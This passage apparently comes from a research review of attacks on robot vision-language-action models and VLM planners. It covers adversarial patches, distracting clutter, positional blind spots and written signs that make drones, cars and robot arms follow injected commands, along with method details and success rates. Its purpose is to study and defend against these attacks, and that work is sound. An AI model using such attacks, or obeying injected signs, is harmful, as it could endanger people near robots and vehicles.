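The sum is the model's average output on a scale from 0 to 1, and y_far is the end of the scale farther from the correct movement. If the correct value is 0.4, y_far is 1 and a correct prediction gives a loss of 0.36. Moving all the probability to the next bin lowers the loss only to about 0.355, while moving it all to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.01. A second objective turns the gripper's direction of travel away from the correct one, and a third makes the model output a particular bin.

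Wang and colleagues report that failure rates rose by up to 100% in simulation and 43% on a real robot. A later re-test used LIBERO, a simulation benchmark with four suites of ten tasks. OpenVLA completed 76.5% of the tasks without a patch, 71.7% with a patch of random noise and none with the strongest UADA patch, so nearly all of the drop came from optimising the patch's pixels.

### A patch for models the attacker has not seen

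Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran that re-test in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, where they tried to make a patch that transfers to other models. They optimised a 50×50-pixel patch, about 5% of a 224×224-pixel frame, on OpenVLA alone. Their attack, UPA-RFAS, changes the features that the model computes from the picture instead of targeting movements. They hoped that other models would compute similar features.

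Let z be the features of a clean frame and z′ those of the same frame with the patch. The patch maximises a weighted sum of four terms:

‖z′ − z‖₁ + contrast + attention + mismatch

The first term rewards a large change in the features. The contrast term rewards a change in their direction, compared with other patched frames. During optimisation, the attacker also adds faint noise to each frame to counteract the patch. Training the patch to overcome this noise should favour effects that other models share.

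The attention term relies on OpenVLA processing the instruction's words together with the image tokens. It selects the words that attend most to the image and rewards any increase in the patch's share of that attention. If "cup" gave the patch's corner 4% of its attention on the image without the patch and 30% with it, the increase would be 26 percentage points. The mismatch term moves the patch's features closer to words for actions and directions, such as "open" and "left", and away from the user's instruction.

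Lu and colleagues offer a measurement and a proof to support the idea that models share features. A linear map from one model's features to another's explained about 65% of the variation. They also prove that if a patch changes the first model's features by Δz, it changes the other's by at least σ‖Δz‖ − ε. Here σ is the smallest factor by which the map scales any change, and ε bounds the change in the unexplained part. This guarantees little in practice, because σ is zero if the map sends changes in even one direction to zero.

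The table shows how many tasks the robots completed in simulation. OpenVLA-OFT is a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, while π0 has a different architecture and training data.

| Model attacked | No patch | Best earlier patch | UPA-RFAS | UPA-RFAS, made with real footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 98.25% | 41.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 97.0% | 60.75% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
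| π0 | 92.0% | 88.5% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

The paper labels the last column "physical", but the researchers optimised its patches on a model trained with real footage and then tested them in the simulator.

The patch transferred well to OpenVLA's descendants and poorly to π0, the same pattern as with attacks on computer-use agents. The small loss on π0 is hard to interpret because the transfer tests had no random-noise control. Random noise had reduced OpenVLA's performance by about 5 points, so the loss of 6 to 8.5 points on π0 could come mostly from having any coloured square in view.

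An ablation suggests that redirecting the robot's attention contributed little to transfer. With all its terms, the patch left the separate OpenVLA-OFT models with 61.5% success. Success rose only to 62.5% without the attention term and 63.5% without the mismatch term, differences that could easily be chance in 400 runs. Removing the two feature terms weakened the attack much more, raising success to 85.75%. Using only action words (71.25%) or only direction words (75.0%) in the mismatch term made the attack weaker than dropping the term altogether.

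### Three assumptions relaxed

Three studies from 2026 each remove something that made earlier attacks unrealistic.

The first, *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026; a different team from that of the 2024 study), limits the attacker to the first 10 to 40 frames of a task when building the patch. The attacker places the patch where the model's attention from the instruction's words is strongest in the last of these frames, then optimizes it for two goals. One is to draw the model's attention for nouns such as "bowl" away from the objects they name. The other is to steer the gripper in whichever of 100 sampled directions would bend its path most sharply.

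Given 30 frames, the new attack made OpenVLA fail in 81.0% of runs on average, compared with 55% to 59% for the three 2024 attacks given the same frames. With 10 frames, the new attack's rate fell to 58.7%. It also worked on Hume, a vision-language-action model with a different architecture. Making the patch took about 50 seconds on a fast processor, and the attacker would still have to print and place it. The attack seems feasible mainly when a robot repeats the same task.

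The second study, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026), makes the patch look ordinary. Its attack, DURA, partly covers a harmless picture with noise and restores it with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into pictures step by step. After each step, DURA nudges the result towards an image that produces the chosen robot action. Without access to gradients, it tries 2,048 random variations at each step and learns from the robot's responses which changes help. At the default setting this takes about 200,000 queries per patch, which the robot's owner would probably notice unless the attacker had a copy of the model. The researchers judged naturalness by six image-quality measures and did not ask people to rate it.

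In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) put a 25 cm square patch on the table beneath an object that the robot has to move. They optimised it on FastWAM, a world action model, which is a robot model that also learns to predict how the scene will change. Their attack, OAPA, maximises the change in the model's last internal tokens before it produces a movement. The simulation accounts for perspective and for objects that cover part of the patch, in both the overhead and wrist camera views. The same patch worked on four other models without further optimisation.

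| | First frames only | DURA | OAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch size | 42×42 pixels, printed at 18 cm | Tested at several sizes; 5% of the image caused 99% failure | 25 cm square |
| Access | Attention and gradients | White-box, or queries that return only actions | White-box to FastWAM, none to the other models |
| Models | OpenVLA, Hume | OpenVLA, π0-FAST | FastWAM and four others |
| Simulated trials | 1,000 per suite | 100 per suite for control of the action | 400 per model and condition |
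| Real robot | Two tasks, 50 trials per condition | One task | Printed patches disrupted tasks |

The next table gives the share of tasks completed. The harmless patch is the natural-looking starting picture for DURA and a random pattern for OAPA. The DURA figures are for the version that uses only queries, and the OAPA figures are for the better of its two variants on FastWAM.

| Test | No patch | Harmless patch | Attack |
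|---|---|---|---|
| First frames, real robot, bottle into pot | 72% | – | 12% |
| First frames, real robot, toy between bowls | 58% | – | 8% |
| DURA, OpenVLA | 76.5% | 60.5% | 14.0% |
| DURA, π0-FAST | 85.5% | 79.2% | 0% |
| OAPA, FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.25% | 32.5% |
| OAPA, LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.25% | 36.75% |
| OAPA, Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.75% |
| OAPA, OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
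| OAPA, π0 | 93.0% | 76.25% | 26.0% |

A patch can disrupt a robot even without an optimised pattern. A random pattern under the object caused more than half of the total loss on FastWAM, but only about a tenth on LaWAM. In the first study, the printed patch reduced success by 50 to 60 points in 50 trials per condition, which is strong evidence that the board disrupted the robot. But the study didn't test a plain board for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the reduction came from the optimised pattern.

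Another problem is that the simulated failure rates in that study may count only runs that the robot would normally complete. One of the older attacks, built from 10 frames, made OpenVLA fail in only 12% of runs on LIBERO's longest tasks, but Han and colleagues report a 46.3% failure rate on those tasks with no patch. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attribute the uncertainty about how well attacks on VLAs work to the lack of a unified evaluation framework.

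Simple image filters offer little protection against these patches. JPEG compression lowered the failure rate under the first-frames attack only from 81.0% to 79.2%, but it removed most of the effect of the faint changes to product photos. A patch that can use any colour can survive much more distortion than those faint changes.

### Making a robot fail or making it obey

In most of these studies, an attack counts as successful if the robot doesn't finish its task. The evidence that attacks can cause such failures is strong in simulation and moderate on real robots. The best physical evidence comes from the 50-trial tests. Lu and colleagues ran only three real tasks, three times each, and every run failed. Despite their paper's title, the robots weren't obeying an attacker's command, because the attack's objective never specified an action.

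Making a robot perform a chosen action is harder, and success can't be inferred from failure rates. Han and colleagues offer the most direct evidence by measuring how often OpenVLA's movement matched the attacker's target. It matched in 25.0% of steps with no patch, 67.3% with the query-only attack and 82.0% with white-box access. This comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that the optimised patch, rather than the mere presence of a patch, caused the robot to freeze, because the 25.0% comes from runs without any patch. A harmless picture might also confuse the robot and stop it moving.

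Their test on a real arm partly fills the gap. The robot was putting a slice of bread into a basket when the researchers inserted the printed patch, and the arm stopped. It resumed when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. This shows that the patch controlled whether the arm moved, but the researchers tested only one task and did not compare the patch with a harmless picture.

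The two behaviours reported on the real arm, staying still and moving forward, are also simple targets. A printed patch looks much the same throughout a task, so it can keep pushing the robot towards one movement. To make a robot carry a cup to a different place, the patch would have to cause different movements at different moments.

OAPA also lets the attacker choose which object the robot fails to handle. On six tasks with two movable objects, Liu and colleagues put the patch under the second one. The robots succeeded only 2% to 3% of the time, but in 87% to 90% of the failed runs they had already handled the first object. This is good evidence that the disruption is local, but weaker evidence of deliberate control. The test included no random pattern under the second object, and the robot may have failed there because it reached the patch late in the task.

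### Context, covering or a false robot

Covering useful pixels can't explain UPA-RFAS's results in simulation, because Lu and colleagues placed the patch where it didn't hide any objects. It may partly explain the results of the first-frames attack, which puts the patch where attention from the instruction's words is strongest, probably often on or near the target object. This placement worked better than random placement, but the comparison can't separate the effect of covering an object from the patch's other effects on the model.

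OAPA's patch lies under the object, so it changes the object's immediate surroundings but leaves the object visible. When Liu and colleagues moved one variant to three fixed places on the table, the robots completed 50% to 91% of tasks, compared with 24% to 49% when the patch was under the object. This is consistent with an effect of local context, but the difference could also arise because the researchers had optimised the patch only for positions under objects, or because a wrist camera probably gets its closest view of the patch as the gripper reaches for the object above it. Optimising a separate patch for each place on the table would show whether closeness to the object itself matters.

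A UADA patch seems to make the model detect a second robot arm, so the model may misjudge where its own gripper is. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) measured how the patch changed each image token and whether the token looked more like the robot or the background. Most of the changes were at the patch, where the tokens came to resemble the robot's. Another attack, *VLA-Hijack* (2026), produces patches that visibly resemble arms and grippers, but it changes tokens across the whole image.

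Lu and colleagues claim that their patch avoids imitating objects, but Wang, Li and Xu found robot-like features in it. Both could be right, because a pattern that looks abstract to a person can still produce the features of a robot arm.

*When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough comparison of patch placements, using an attack suite called VLA-Fool. Patches on the robot's arm made OpenVLA fail in every simulated run, while patches that imitated objects in the scene made it fail in 75.4% of runs. This fits the idea that the robot's view of itself is a weak point, although a patch there also covers part of the arm and moves with it. The study used only five trials per task and gave no failure rate for clean images. Ordinary salt-and-pepper noise over the whole image made OpenVLA fail in 84.9% of runs, more than the optimised object patches did, so much of the problem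 may be that OpenVLA is fragile in general.

VLA-Fool also includes attacks that disturb the match between image and instruction, and these caused failure in 95.6% to 100% of runs on average. Simple image noise also made the robot fail, which contradicts Yan and colleagues' conclusion that breaking this match is necessary as well as sufficient for failure. The attacker in these tests could change the instruction as well as the image.

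These patches therefore exploit context differently from the corner patch on YOLOv2, which partly relied on the detector's expectations about scenes. A VLA has to work out the position of its own arm from the picture, and a false arm can corrupt that estimate without touching the cup. But the robot's joint sensors still report the arm's true position, so Wang, Li and Xu detect patches by comparing that position with the one inferred from the model's features. This check might miss an attack like OAPA if the patch disturbs the model's view of the object above it but not its view of the arm. Another defence, *RECLAIM* (2026), uses the robot model's own attention to guide the removal of patches.

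## Ordinary clutter and changed backgrounds in front of robots

In the patch studies, even a random pattern or a harmless picture often made robots fail, so part of the damage came from having something unfamiliar in view. Studies of ordinary clutter and backgrounds measure that effect on its own. They also matter for security, because an attacker may need only a few well-placed kitchen utensils to disrupt a robot.

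### Household objects on the table

Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025), in *Distracted Robot*, tested five robot control models, or policies, on six simple tasks, such as lifting a cola can or stacking cubes, in a realistic simulator. They generated 6,000 scenes, each with 1 to 12 extra objects picked at random from a set of 61 and placed randomly. To keep the tasks possible, they left space around the target, rejected scenes where clutter hid more than half of it, and excluded objects that would make the instruction ambiguous.

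| Policy | Success, original scenes | Success, clutter | Success without touching clutter | Touched clutter | Failed to grasp the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octo | 17.3% | 11.7% | 1.1% | 86.7% | 43.9% |
| OpenVLA | 53.3% | 26.2% | 7.0% | 59.0% | 28.2% |
| SpatialVLA | 58.7% | 24.0% | 8.4% | 68.4% | 44.4% |
| π0 | 71.1% | 47.0% | 9.3% | 84.0% | 28.7% |
| CogACT | 74.3% | 48.0% | 10.2% | 87.2% | 39.5% |

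Octo and OpenVLA attempted only some of the tasks, so their rows are not comparable with the others. The last column also includes runs in which the gripper closed on nothing, so it doesn't give the rate of wrong grasps. The robot did grasp the wrong object in some runs, taking a screwdriver instead of a spoon in one scene and a blue tin of meat instead of a green drinks can in another.

Collisions probably caused some of the failures, since about four in five of π0's successes involved touching another object. The lower success rates alone therefore don't show that the policies misread the scene. Clutter also hid part of the target in some scenes, and success fell steeply as the hidden share rose to about 20%. Performance stayed roughly stable as the number of objects rose above five.

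Policies with similar average performance failed in different scenes. π0 succeeded in only about 45% of the scenes where CogACT did. In about 67% of scenes, at least one of the three policies that attempted every task succeeded. A scene that causes one policy to fail may therefore not affect another in the same way.

Clutter also causes errors in real robots. In *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025), π0 completed 26 of 30 pick-and-place trials on a clear table and 11 of 30 with distractors. Rasouli and colleagues also tested π0 on a real arm and found that a single extra object could make it misidentify the target.

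### Changes that did more damage than clutter

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on the LIBERO tasks, changing one aspect of the tasks at a time. The table shows the average percentage-point drop in success rate across all ten models and the success rates of three of them.

| Change | Average drop | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5% | 97.1% | 94.2% |
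| Camera position and angle | 62.1 | 1.1% | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 60.1 | 4.1% | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Blur, fog and similar noise | 39.8 | 19.3% | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Added objects or moved target | 29.7 | 31.6% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Lighting | 29.6 | 4.4% | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 25.3 | 26.8% | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Wall and table textures | 23.1 | 25.3% | 92.4% | 78.5% |

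The camera and the starting pose mattered most on average, but the ranking depends on how large the researchers made each change. They describe their changes as modest, yet some doubled the camera's distance or moved it far around the scene. A small change to either the camera or the starting pose might do less harm than a badly placed object.

The row for objects combines two changes: adding extra objects and moving the target. When Fei and colleagues separated them, extra objects lowered success only marginally for five models, including π0, while moving the target lowered it a lot. They conclude that these models had learned to focus on the target.

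Their other experiments suggest that objects elsewhere on the table didn't distract the models because they were repeating memorised movements to memorised places, without recognising the target. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, the models usually still went for the original object.

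### Why studies disagree about backgrounds

In LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT lost less than 5 points when given new textures, while OpenVLA lost 51. The tasks were the same and OpenVLA-OFT is built on OpenVLA, so the fine-tuning method seems to matter a great deal. OpenVLA-OFT's wrist camera can't explain the difference, because a version without one lost only 3 points.

The effect also depends on which part of the background changes. In *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025) varied the surroundings of a single object on a real table. A new backdrop behind the table had a mild effect on π0 and two other policies. Coloured papers scattered on the table lowered the policies' scores by roughly 10 to 15 points, and a patterned tablecloth lowered them by another 5 to 15. Similarly, a printed patch did more harm under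 the object than elsewhere on the table. LIBERO-Plus averages over walls and tabletops, which may hide this difference.

However, the same training doesn't guarantee the same result across models. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned all their policies on the same 2,000 demonstrations, but π0.5, the successor to π0, did much worse with the new backdrop and almost always failed with the coloured papers.

Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, found that new tiles in a toy kitchen substantially reduced success for Octo and OpenVLA. But they deliberately chose realistic changes that weakened the policies, whereas the textures in LIBERO-Plus came from a large collection. Their results show that a changed background can substantially reduce success, but not how often ordinary backgrounds do so.

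### Random objects and look-alikes

Clutter can be random objects, which test whether a policy still works when the scene looks unfamiliar, or objects that resemble the target, which test how the policy identifies it. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (Song, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds and found that most failures occurred with look-alikes. With 18 look-alikes on the table, π0 put the spoon on the towel in only 43.0% of runs.

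The wording of the instruction also affected π0's success rate when the extra objects were of the same kind as the target. With four of them, the rate fell from 86% to 75% when the instruction asked for a "green spoon", and from 85% to 57% when it asked for a "spoon with green handle". π0 seems to connect the colour with the scene without reliably identifying which part should be green.

Associations between words can mislead a robot too. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put an orange next to a carton of orange juice and asked for the juice. All the models they examined often moved the wrong object. In a carrot task, adding objects or using the phrase "rabbit's favorite vegetables" did not cause many such errors on its own, but errors rose sharply when the phrase was combined with a toy bunny, especially for a fine-tuned π0. The measure counts any other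 object that moved, including those knocked by accident, but accidental knocks alone would not explain why the wording made such a difference.

In most failures with ordinary distractors, the robot found the target but then failed to grasp or place it. The fine-tuned π0 brought its gripper close to the correct object in 82.9% of runs but completed the task in only 25.2%.

Vo and colleagues put one object on the table and asked for a different one, so the correct response was to do nothing. Three versions of π0 often picked up the object anyway, in many cases more than 75% of the time. Every training demonstration had shown a single object for the robot to pick up, so the policies could succeed without using the object's name. With four distractors, π0 completed only 5% of tasks.

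Robot policies can also use position as a shortcut for identifying an object. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), policies frequently grasped a red block that had replaced a red apple in the same spot. π0.5 rejected the block in 85% of trials on a clear table, but this result did not hold in cluttered scenes.

### Painting over the clutter

One remedy is to edit the camera image before it reaches the policy. Concept-gated visual distillation, a method by Song and colleagues, first uses the instruction to list the things to keep. For "Put spoon on towel", these are the spoon, the towel and the robot. A second list names possible clutter, such as forks and spatulas. A segmentation model then outlines everything on both lists in the first frame.

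The segmentation model may also label a spatula as a spoon, so the method compares its confidence in the two labels. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.6 that a spatula is a spoon and 0.9 that it is a spatula. The difference is −0.3, so its final score as a spoon is (1 − 0.3) × 0.6 = 0.42. A real spoon with confidences of 0.8 and 0.3 would score (1 + 0.5) × 0.8 = 1.2. The method keeps the highest-scoring candidate and uses an inpainting model to replace the clutter with plausible background. It reuses this clean background in later frames and adds the live image of the arm on top.

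With 18 look-alikes, changing only the picture raised π0's success from 43.0% to 77.5%. The utensils stayed on the table, so much of the original loss must have come from perception rather than from collisions. This is some of the best evidence that clutter harms robots through visual context.

Editing mistakes reduce the benefit. When the method skipped the comparison of labels, it sometimes painted over the real spoon, and success fell to 65.0%. Filling the gaps with a flat average colour instead of realistic background lowered success to 56.5%, probably because the blotches were themselves distracting.

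On a task with a carrot and a plate, the method consistently did worse than leaving the clutter in view. Song and colleagues suggest that some clutter makes the scene more like the training data, and that inpainting can distort the picture. Using the editor to inpaint patches of bare table in an uncluttered scene would help separate these explanations.

The method takes 4.9 seconds to prepare the first frame and lengthens each step from 317 to 421 milliseconds. If someone moves an object after the first frame, the stored background no longer matches the table. The robot can't avoid an obstacle that the editor has hidden. Song and colleagues measured task success but not collisions.

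Hancock and colleagues remove only the objects that affect the robot's movement. GPT-4o first lists the irrelevant things in view. The system blurs each one in turn and compares the policy's planned movement a with its movement ã on the blurred frame:

Δ = average of ‖a − ã‖

The system paints over the object if Δ is at least 2 mm, and recolours a background region if Δ is at least 1 mm.

Distractors lowered Octo's success rate by about 40 percentage points from 67%, and this method's selective removal restored it. Removing every irrelevant object did not, perhaps because Octo's training scenes also contained clutter and each edit risks making the picture less realistic. OpenVLA's success rate dropped from 100% to about 60% with distractors, and both selective and complete removal recovered 20 to 25 points. GPT-4o often missed some pot lids, which may explain why the recovery was incomplete.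 Processing took about two seconds, which is slow for a policy that can otherwise run 13 times a second.

### Showing the policy only the target

Vo and colleagues go further and hide almost everything. Their system outlines and numbers every object. A VLM picks the numbers of those the instruction requires, then finds the same objects in the wrist camera's view. The system blacks out the rest and converts what remains into a depth map, which shows shape and distance but not colour or texture.

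With four distractors, this raised π0's success from 5% to 85%. Most of the gain came from hiding the other objects, since a version with ordinary colours reached 83%. Depth helped more with objects absent from training, raising success from 70% to 78%. When the requested object was missing, the robot correctly did nothing in about 95% of trials.

The comparison favours the method because none of the policies had trained on cluttered scenes. Rasouli and colleagues showed that training on such scenes helps by itself. After they added demonstrations with distractors to the training data, π0's success rate on a real arm rose from 47% to 65%, although some of the gain may come from having about twice as many demonstrations.

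Each control cycle took 0.78 seconds instead of 0.15. Vo and colleagues limited the increase in total task time to about 13% by running some stages in parallel and skipping unnecessary ones. In very dense clutter, the system could merge the target with an object in front of it and pass both to the policy.

*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos et al., 2026) builds a similar idea into the policy. The policy receives a heatmap of where the named object is, and training often hides the other visual features so that the policy learns to rely on the heatmap. All these approaches still depend on identifying the right object, so if the first stage selects a look-alike, every later stage could go wrong too.

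### From average clutter to the worst arrangement

A robot's average performance in random clutter is a poor predictor of its performance against an attacker who arranges the clutter. Suppose an extra object can go in 49 places on a table. The robot fails 10% of the time when the object is in 42 of them and 90% of the time when it is in the other seven. Random placement gives an average failure rate of about 21%, but an attacker who knows the seven bad places can make the robot fail 90% of the time.

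Random tests also cover few of the possibilities. There are about 5.9 million ways to choose five objects from the 61 that Rasouli and colleagues used, without counting the different ways to place them. An attacker could also combine clutter with other changes. If one change preserved 80% of a robot's successes and another preserved 70%, both together would preserve 56% if their effects were independent. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and found that the pairs consistently reduced success more than this calculation predicts.

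In *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models*, An, He and colleagues (2026) searched for the places where a single irrelevant object does the most harm. They divided the table into a 7×7 grid and ran the robot 20 times with the object in each cell, keeping everything else fixed. They then selected the seven cells whose failure rates most clearly exceeded the rate elsewhere. The search takes 980 runs and requires only a record of whether each run succeeded, not access to the model.

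Selecting the worst cells from so few runs can exaggerate the danger. If the true failure rate were 20% everywhere, at least one of the 49 cells would probably show 40% or more by chance. An and colleagues therefore compared their selections with a test ten times as large. The larger test also showed that harmful positions clustered together in a way that chance alone would not produce. On average, 64% of the area they selected was in the blind spots found by the larger test, and they found 82% of those blind spots.

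Failure rates across the five policies and two benchmarks ranged from 15% to 58%, but these are averages over all positions, so the rates at the worst positions must be higher. The harmful positions differed between policies, which suggests that an attacker would have to repeat the search for each policy. At some of these positions, the object may physically block the arm. Painting the object out of the camera images while leaving it on the table would show how many of the failures come from perception.

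An and colleagues reduced these failures by fine-tuning each policy on successful demonstrations recorded with the object in the blind spots. Overall failure rates fell by 40% to 85%. For π0.5 on LIBERO, the rate fell from 31% to 16% after one round and 8% after two, then rose to 10% after a third. These tests moved one object around one scene, so an attacker could still search for a different object or combination of objects that the new training did not cover.

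## Written signs that robots and vehicles take as instructions

An attacker can make a robot take a chosen action more easily with a written sign than with clutter or printed patches, which can make the robot fail but rarely make it do what the attacker wants. Signs have this effect because many robots and vehicles now use VLMs to plan their actions, and these models read text in the camera image. The attacker's words reach the planner in the same way as genuine road signs and warning labels.

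### From a wrong label to a wrong action

The earliest attacks with written words only changed how a model classified a picture. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. They found units that respond to one idea in many forms, such as a photograph of a spider and the written word "spider". OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, an article about the same work, describes a unit that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. Adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog could make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. A label reading "iPod" made it classify an apple as an iPod. OpenAI called these typographic attacks and noted that, unlike an adversarial patch, they require only pen and paper.

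*SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to VLMs that answer questions about pictures. A language model receives the picture, the question and the correct answer. It generates a short wrong answer and selects a surface where writing would look natural, such as a wall or a T-shirt. An image generator then adds the words. GPT-4o's average error rate rose from 15.8% to 33.8%. The tests with printed text covered only four scenes.

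The words worked best when they were a possible answer to the question and fitted the scene. In two pictures that the researchers examined closely, the words had the strongest effect when they were near the object the question was about, such as a towel whose colour the model had to name. This suggests that the model treats nearby writing as evidence about the object, although two pictures are a very small sample.

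When a model's answer controls a machine, words in the scene can change the machine's actions in two ways. A false label, such as "police" on an ordinary car, gives the planner false information. A command, such as an order to turn left, gives no false information about the scene and works only if the planner treats the sign as authoritative.

### Choosing the words and the colours

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed signs of both kinds for drones and cars. They assume an attacker who can put up a sign but can't tamper with the vehicle or its software. The attacker can test signs beforehand through black-box access to the same model, and knows the vehicle's task and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Burbano and colleagues argue that system prompts often leak or appear in product documentation.

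The attacker looks for a wording w and an appearance θ that maximise the number of training images i for which

f(p, Iᵢ + sign(w, θ)) = yᵢ

where f is the model, p the system prompt, Iᵢ the image and yᵢ the output the attacker wants. One sign has to work on many images because the attacker doesn't know exactly what the camera will see.

The search has two stages. In the first, a language model proposes short phrases, taking useful words from the system prompt. Software draws each phrase on the training images in plain, high-contrast colours and measures how often it works. The language model uses these results to propose better phrases. This stage produces a list of about ten phrases.

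The second stage searches for the best combination of phrase, letter colour and, in two of the three simulated tasks, background colour. It draws random combinations, tests them, and makes the features of the best ones more likely in the next round. For example, each of ten phrases might start with a 10% chance of being drawn. If one phrase appears in six of the ten best signs, the simplest version of the method raises its chance to about 60%.

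### Drones, cars and a false police car

Burbano and colleagues tested the signs on three tasks. In the landing task, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one that had the sign on it. In the driving task, the DriveLM system used a VLM to answer a series of questions about six camera views and then chose an action. In the tracking task, the CloudTrack drone system searched for a particular police department's car, and the attacker put writing on an ordinary car.

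The table shows how often the model gave the output the attacker wanted. The new images played no part in the search.

| Task and model | No attack | SceneTAP | CHAI | New images, no attack | New images, CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, GPT-4o | 0% | 6.3% | 72.8% | 0% | 71.4% |
| Landing, InternVL2.5 | 15.5% | 26.5% | 66.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Tracking, GPT-4o | 0% | 77.0% | 92.0% | 0% | 91.0% |
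| Tracking, InternVL2.5 | 14.5% | 42.5% | 92.5% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving, GPT-4o | 6.2% | 55.7% | 81.8% | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| Driving, InternVL2.5 | 29.4% | 47.7% | 54.7% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

The evidence is strong for GPT-4o because it rarely gave the attacker's output when no sign was present. The evidence is much weaker for InternVL2.5 on driving, because the model often gave that output even without a sign, and the 7-point difference between the two attacks is smaller than the reported spread of about 13 points.

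The comparison also favours CHAI because CHAI learns from the target's answers over many attempts, while SceneTAP makes one attempt per picture and is designed to look natural. SceneTAP came closest to CHAI on GPT-4o in the tracking task, where a false label on a car is enough to fool the model, as in the original typographic attack.

Searching over many images made the signs more reliable. When the researchers made a separate landing sign for each image, GPT-4o chose the wrong roof 84% of the time on those images but 48% of the time on new ones.

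Burbano and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than appearance. With poorly chosen words, optimised colours achieved only 6.3% on the landing task with GPT-4o and 0% on the tracking task. Phrases from the list in plain colours achieved 25.5% on landing and 86.5% on tracking. The full method raised the landing result to 72.8%, but that gain probably comes partly from wording, not only from colour, because the full method could settle on the best phrase while the plain-colour test used every phrase on the list.

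The researchers also ran the landing task as a continuous simulated flight. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof, but when the debris-covered roof had the sign, the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

### Printed signs in front of a vehicle

For a physical test, Burbano and colleagues placed a small robot car behind another one, so that the correct command was to stop. They printed the signs and put them on the car in front or beside it. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 87.8% of cases with the sign on the car and 92.5% with the sign beside it, compared with 4.3% without a sign. For InternVL2.5, the rates were 54.3%, 42.1% and 17.4%. These figures seem to count commands in response to photographs rather than collisions. The comparison used no sign at all, so the test doesn't show how the models would have responded to a harmless sign.

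In one example, GPT-4o recognised the other vehicle and the danger of a collision, but still told the car to proceed because of the sign. Unlike the corner patch on YOLOv2, the sign didn't stop the model from detecting objects.

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, assumed an attacker who knows even less, one who never queries the target system and doesn't know what the user will ask. The signs address the assistant by name because, in a small test, models were more likely to obey text that did so. The attacker uses one open model to select a phrase that is easy to read, and another to find a place that attracts attention.

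On a real ground vehicle, the attack succeeded in 80% to 98% of trials, depending on which of six models planned the route. But a trial counted as a success if the model's output contained the word the sign was meant to elicit, so a refusal that mentioned the word would also have counted.

The sign has to be legible to the camera. With GPT-4o, the attack's success rate fell from 93% at one metre to 36% at five metres. Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to changes in viewpoint, but at an angle of 60 degrees its success rates on the vehicle were only 3% to 31%. These limits protect a fixed camera more than a moving vehicle, which may drive towards the sign until the sign is legible.

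Writing a sign in a language other than English could make it harder for bystanders to understand. Burbano and colleagues show one example each of signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English that made the driving system turn left. Ling and colleagues found that the effect depended on the model. Signs in Chinese, French and Spanish worked on GPT-4o in 87% to 88% of cases, compared with 95% for English signs. On GPT-4 Turbo, they worked in 19% to 24% of cases, compared with 98% for English signs.

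### Notes beside a robot arm

*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested which kinds of message work as attacks on planners for robot arms. The task was to put plastic fruit in a blue basket, with green and red baskets beside it. The researchers wrote 20 attack notes and one friendly, neutral note, and photographed each in three arrangements of the table. They gave each photograph to three models with three versions of the user's command, and repeated each combination ten times, for 5,670 trials in total. The models only wrote plans, which were not carried out by a robot arm.

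An attack succeeded if the plan named the item and basket specified in the note. Attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The neutral note never produced such a plan. The ranges in this table cover the three versions of the command.

| Kind of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary label | 0% | 0% | 0% |
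| Changes the sorting rule | 0–20% | 0–38% | 0–6% |
| Claims to come from the system, an operator or a safety rule | 57–80% | 63–80% | 6–13% |
| Contradicts the command | 20–40% | 23–47% | 5–9% |

The result of zero for ordinary labels may not be very informative. Every note lay in the same place below the row of baskets, so a label that named no colour didn't clearly indicate a wrong basket.

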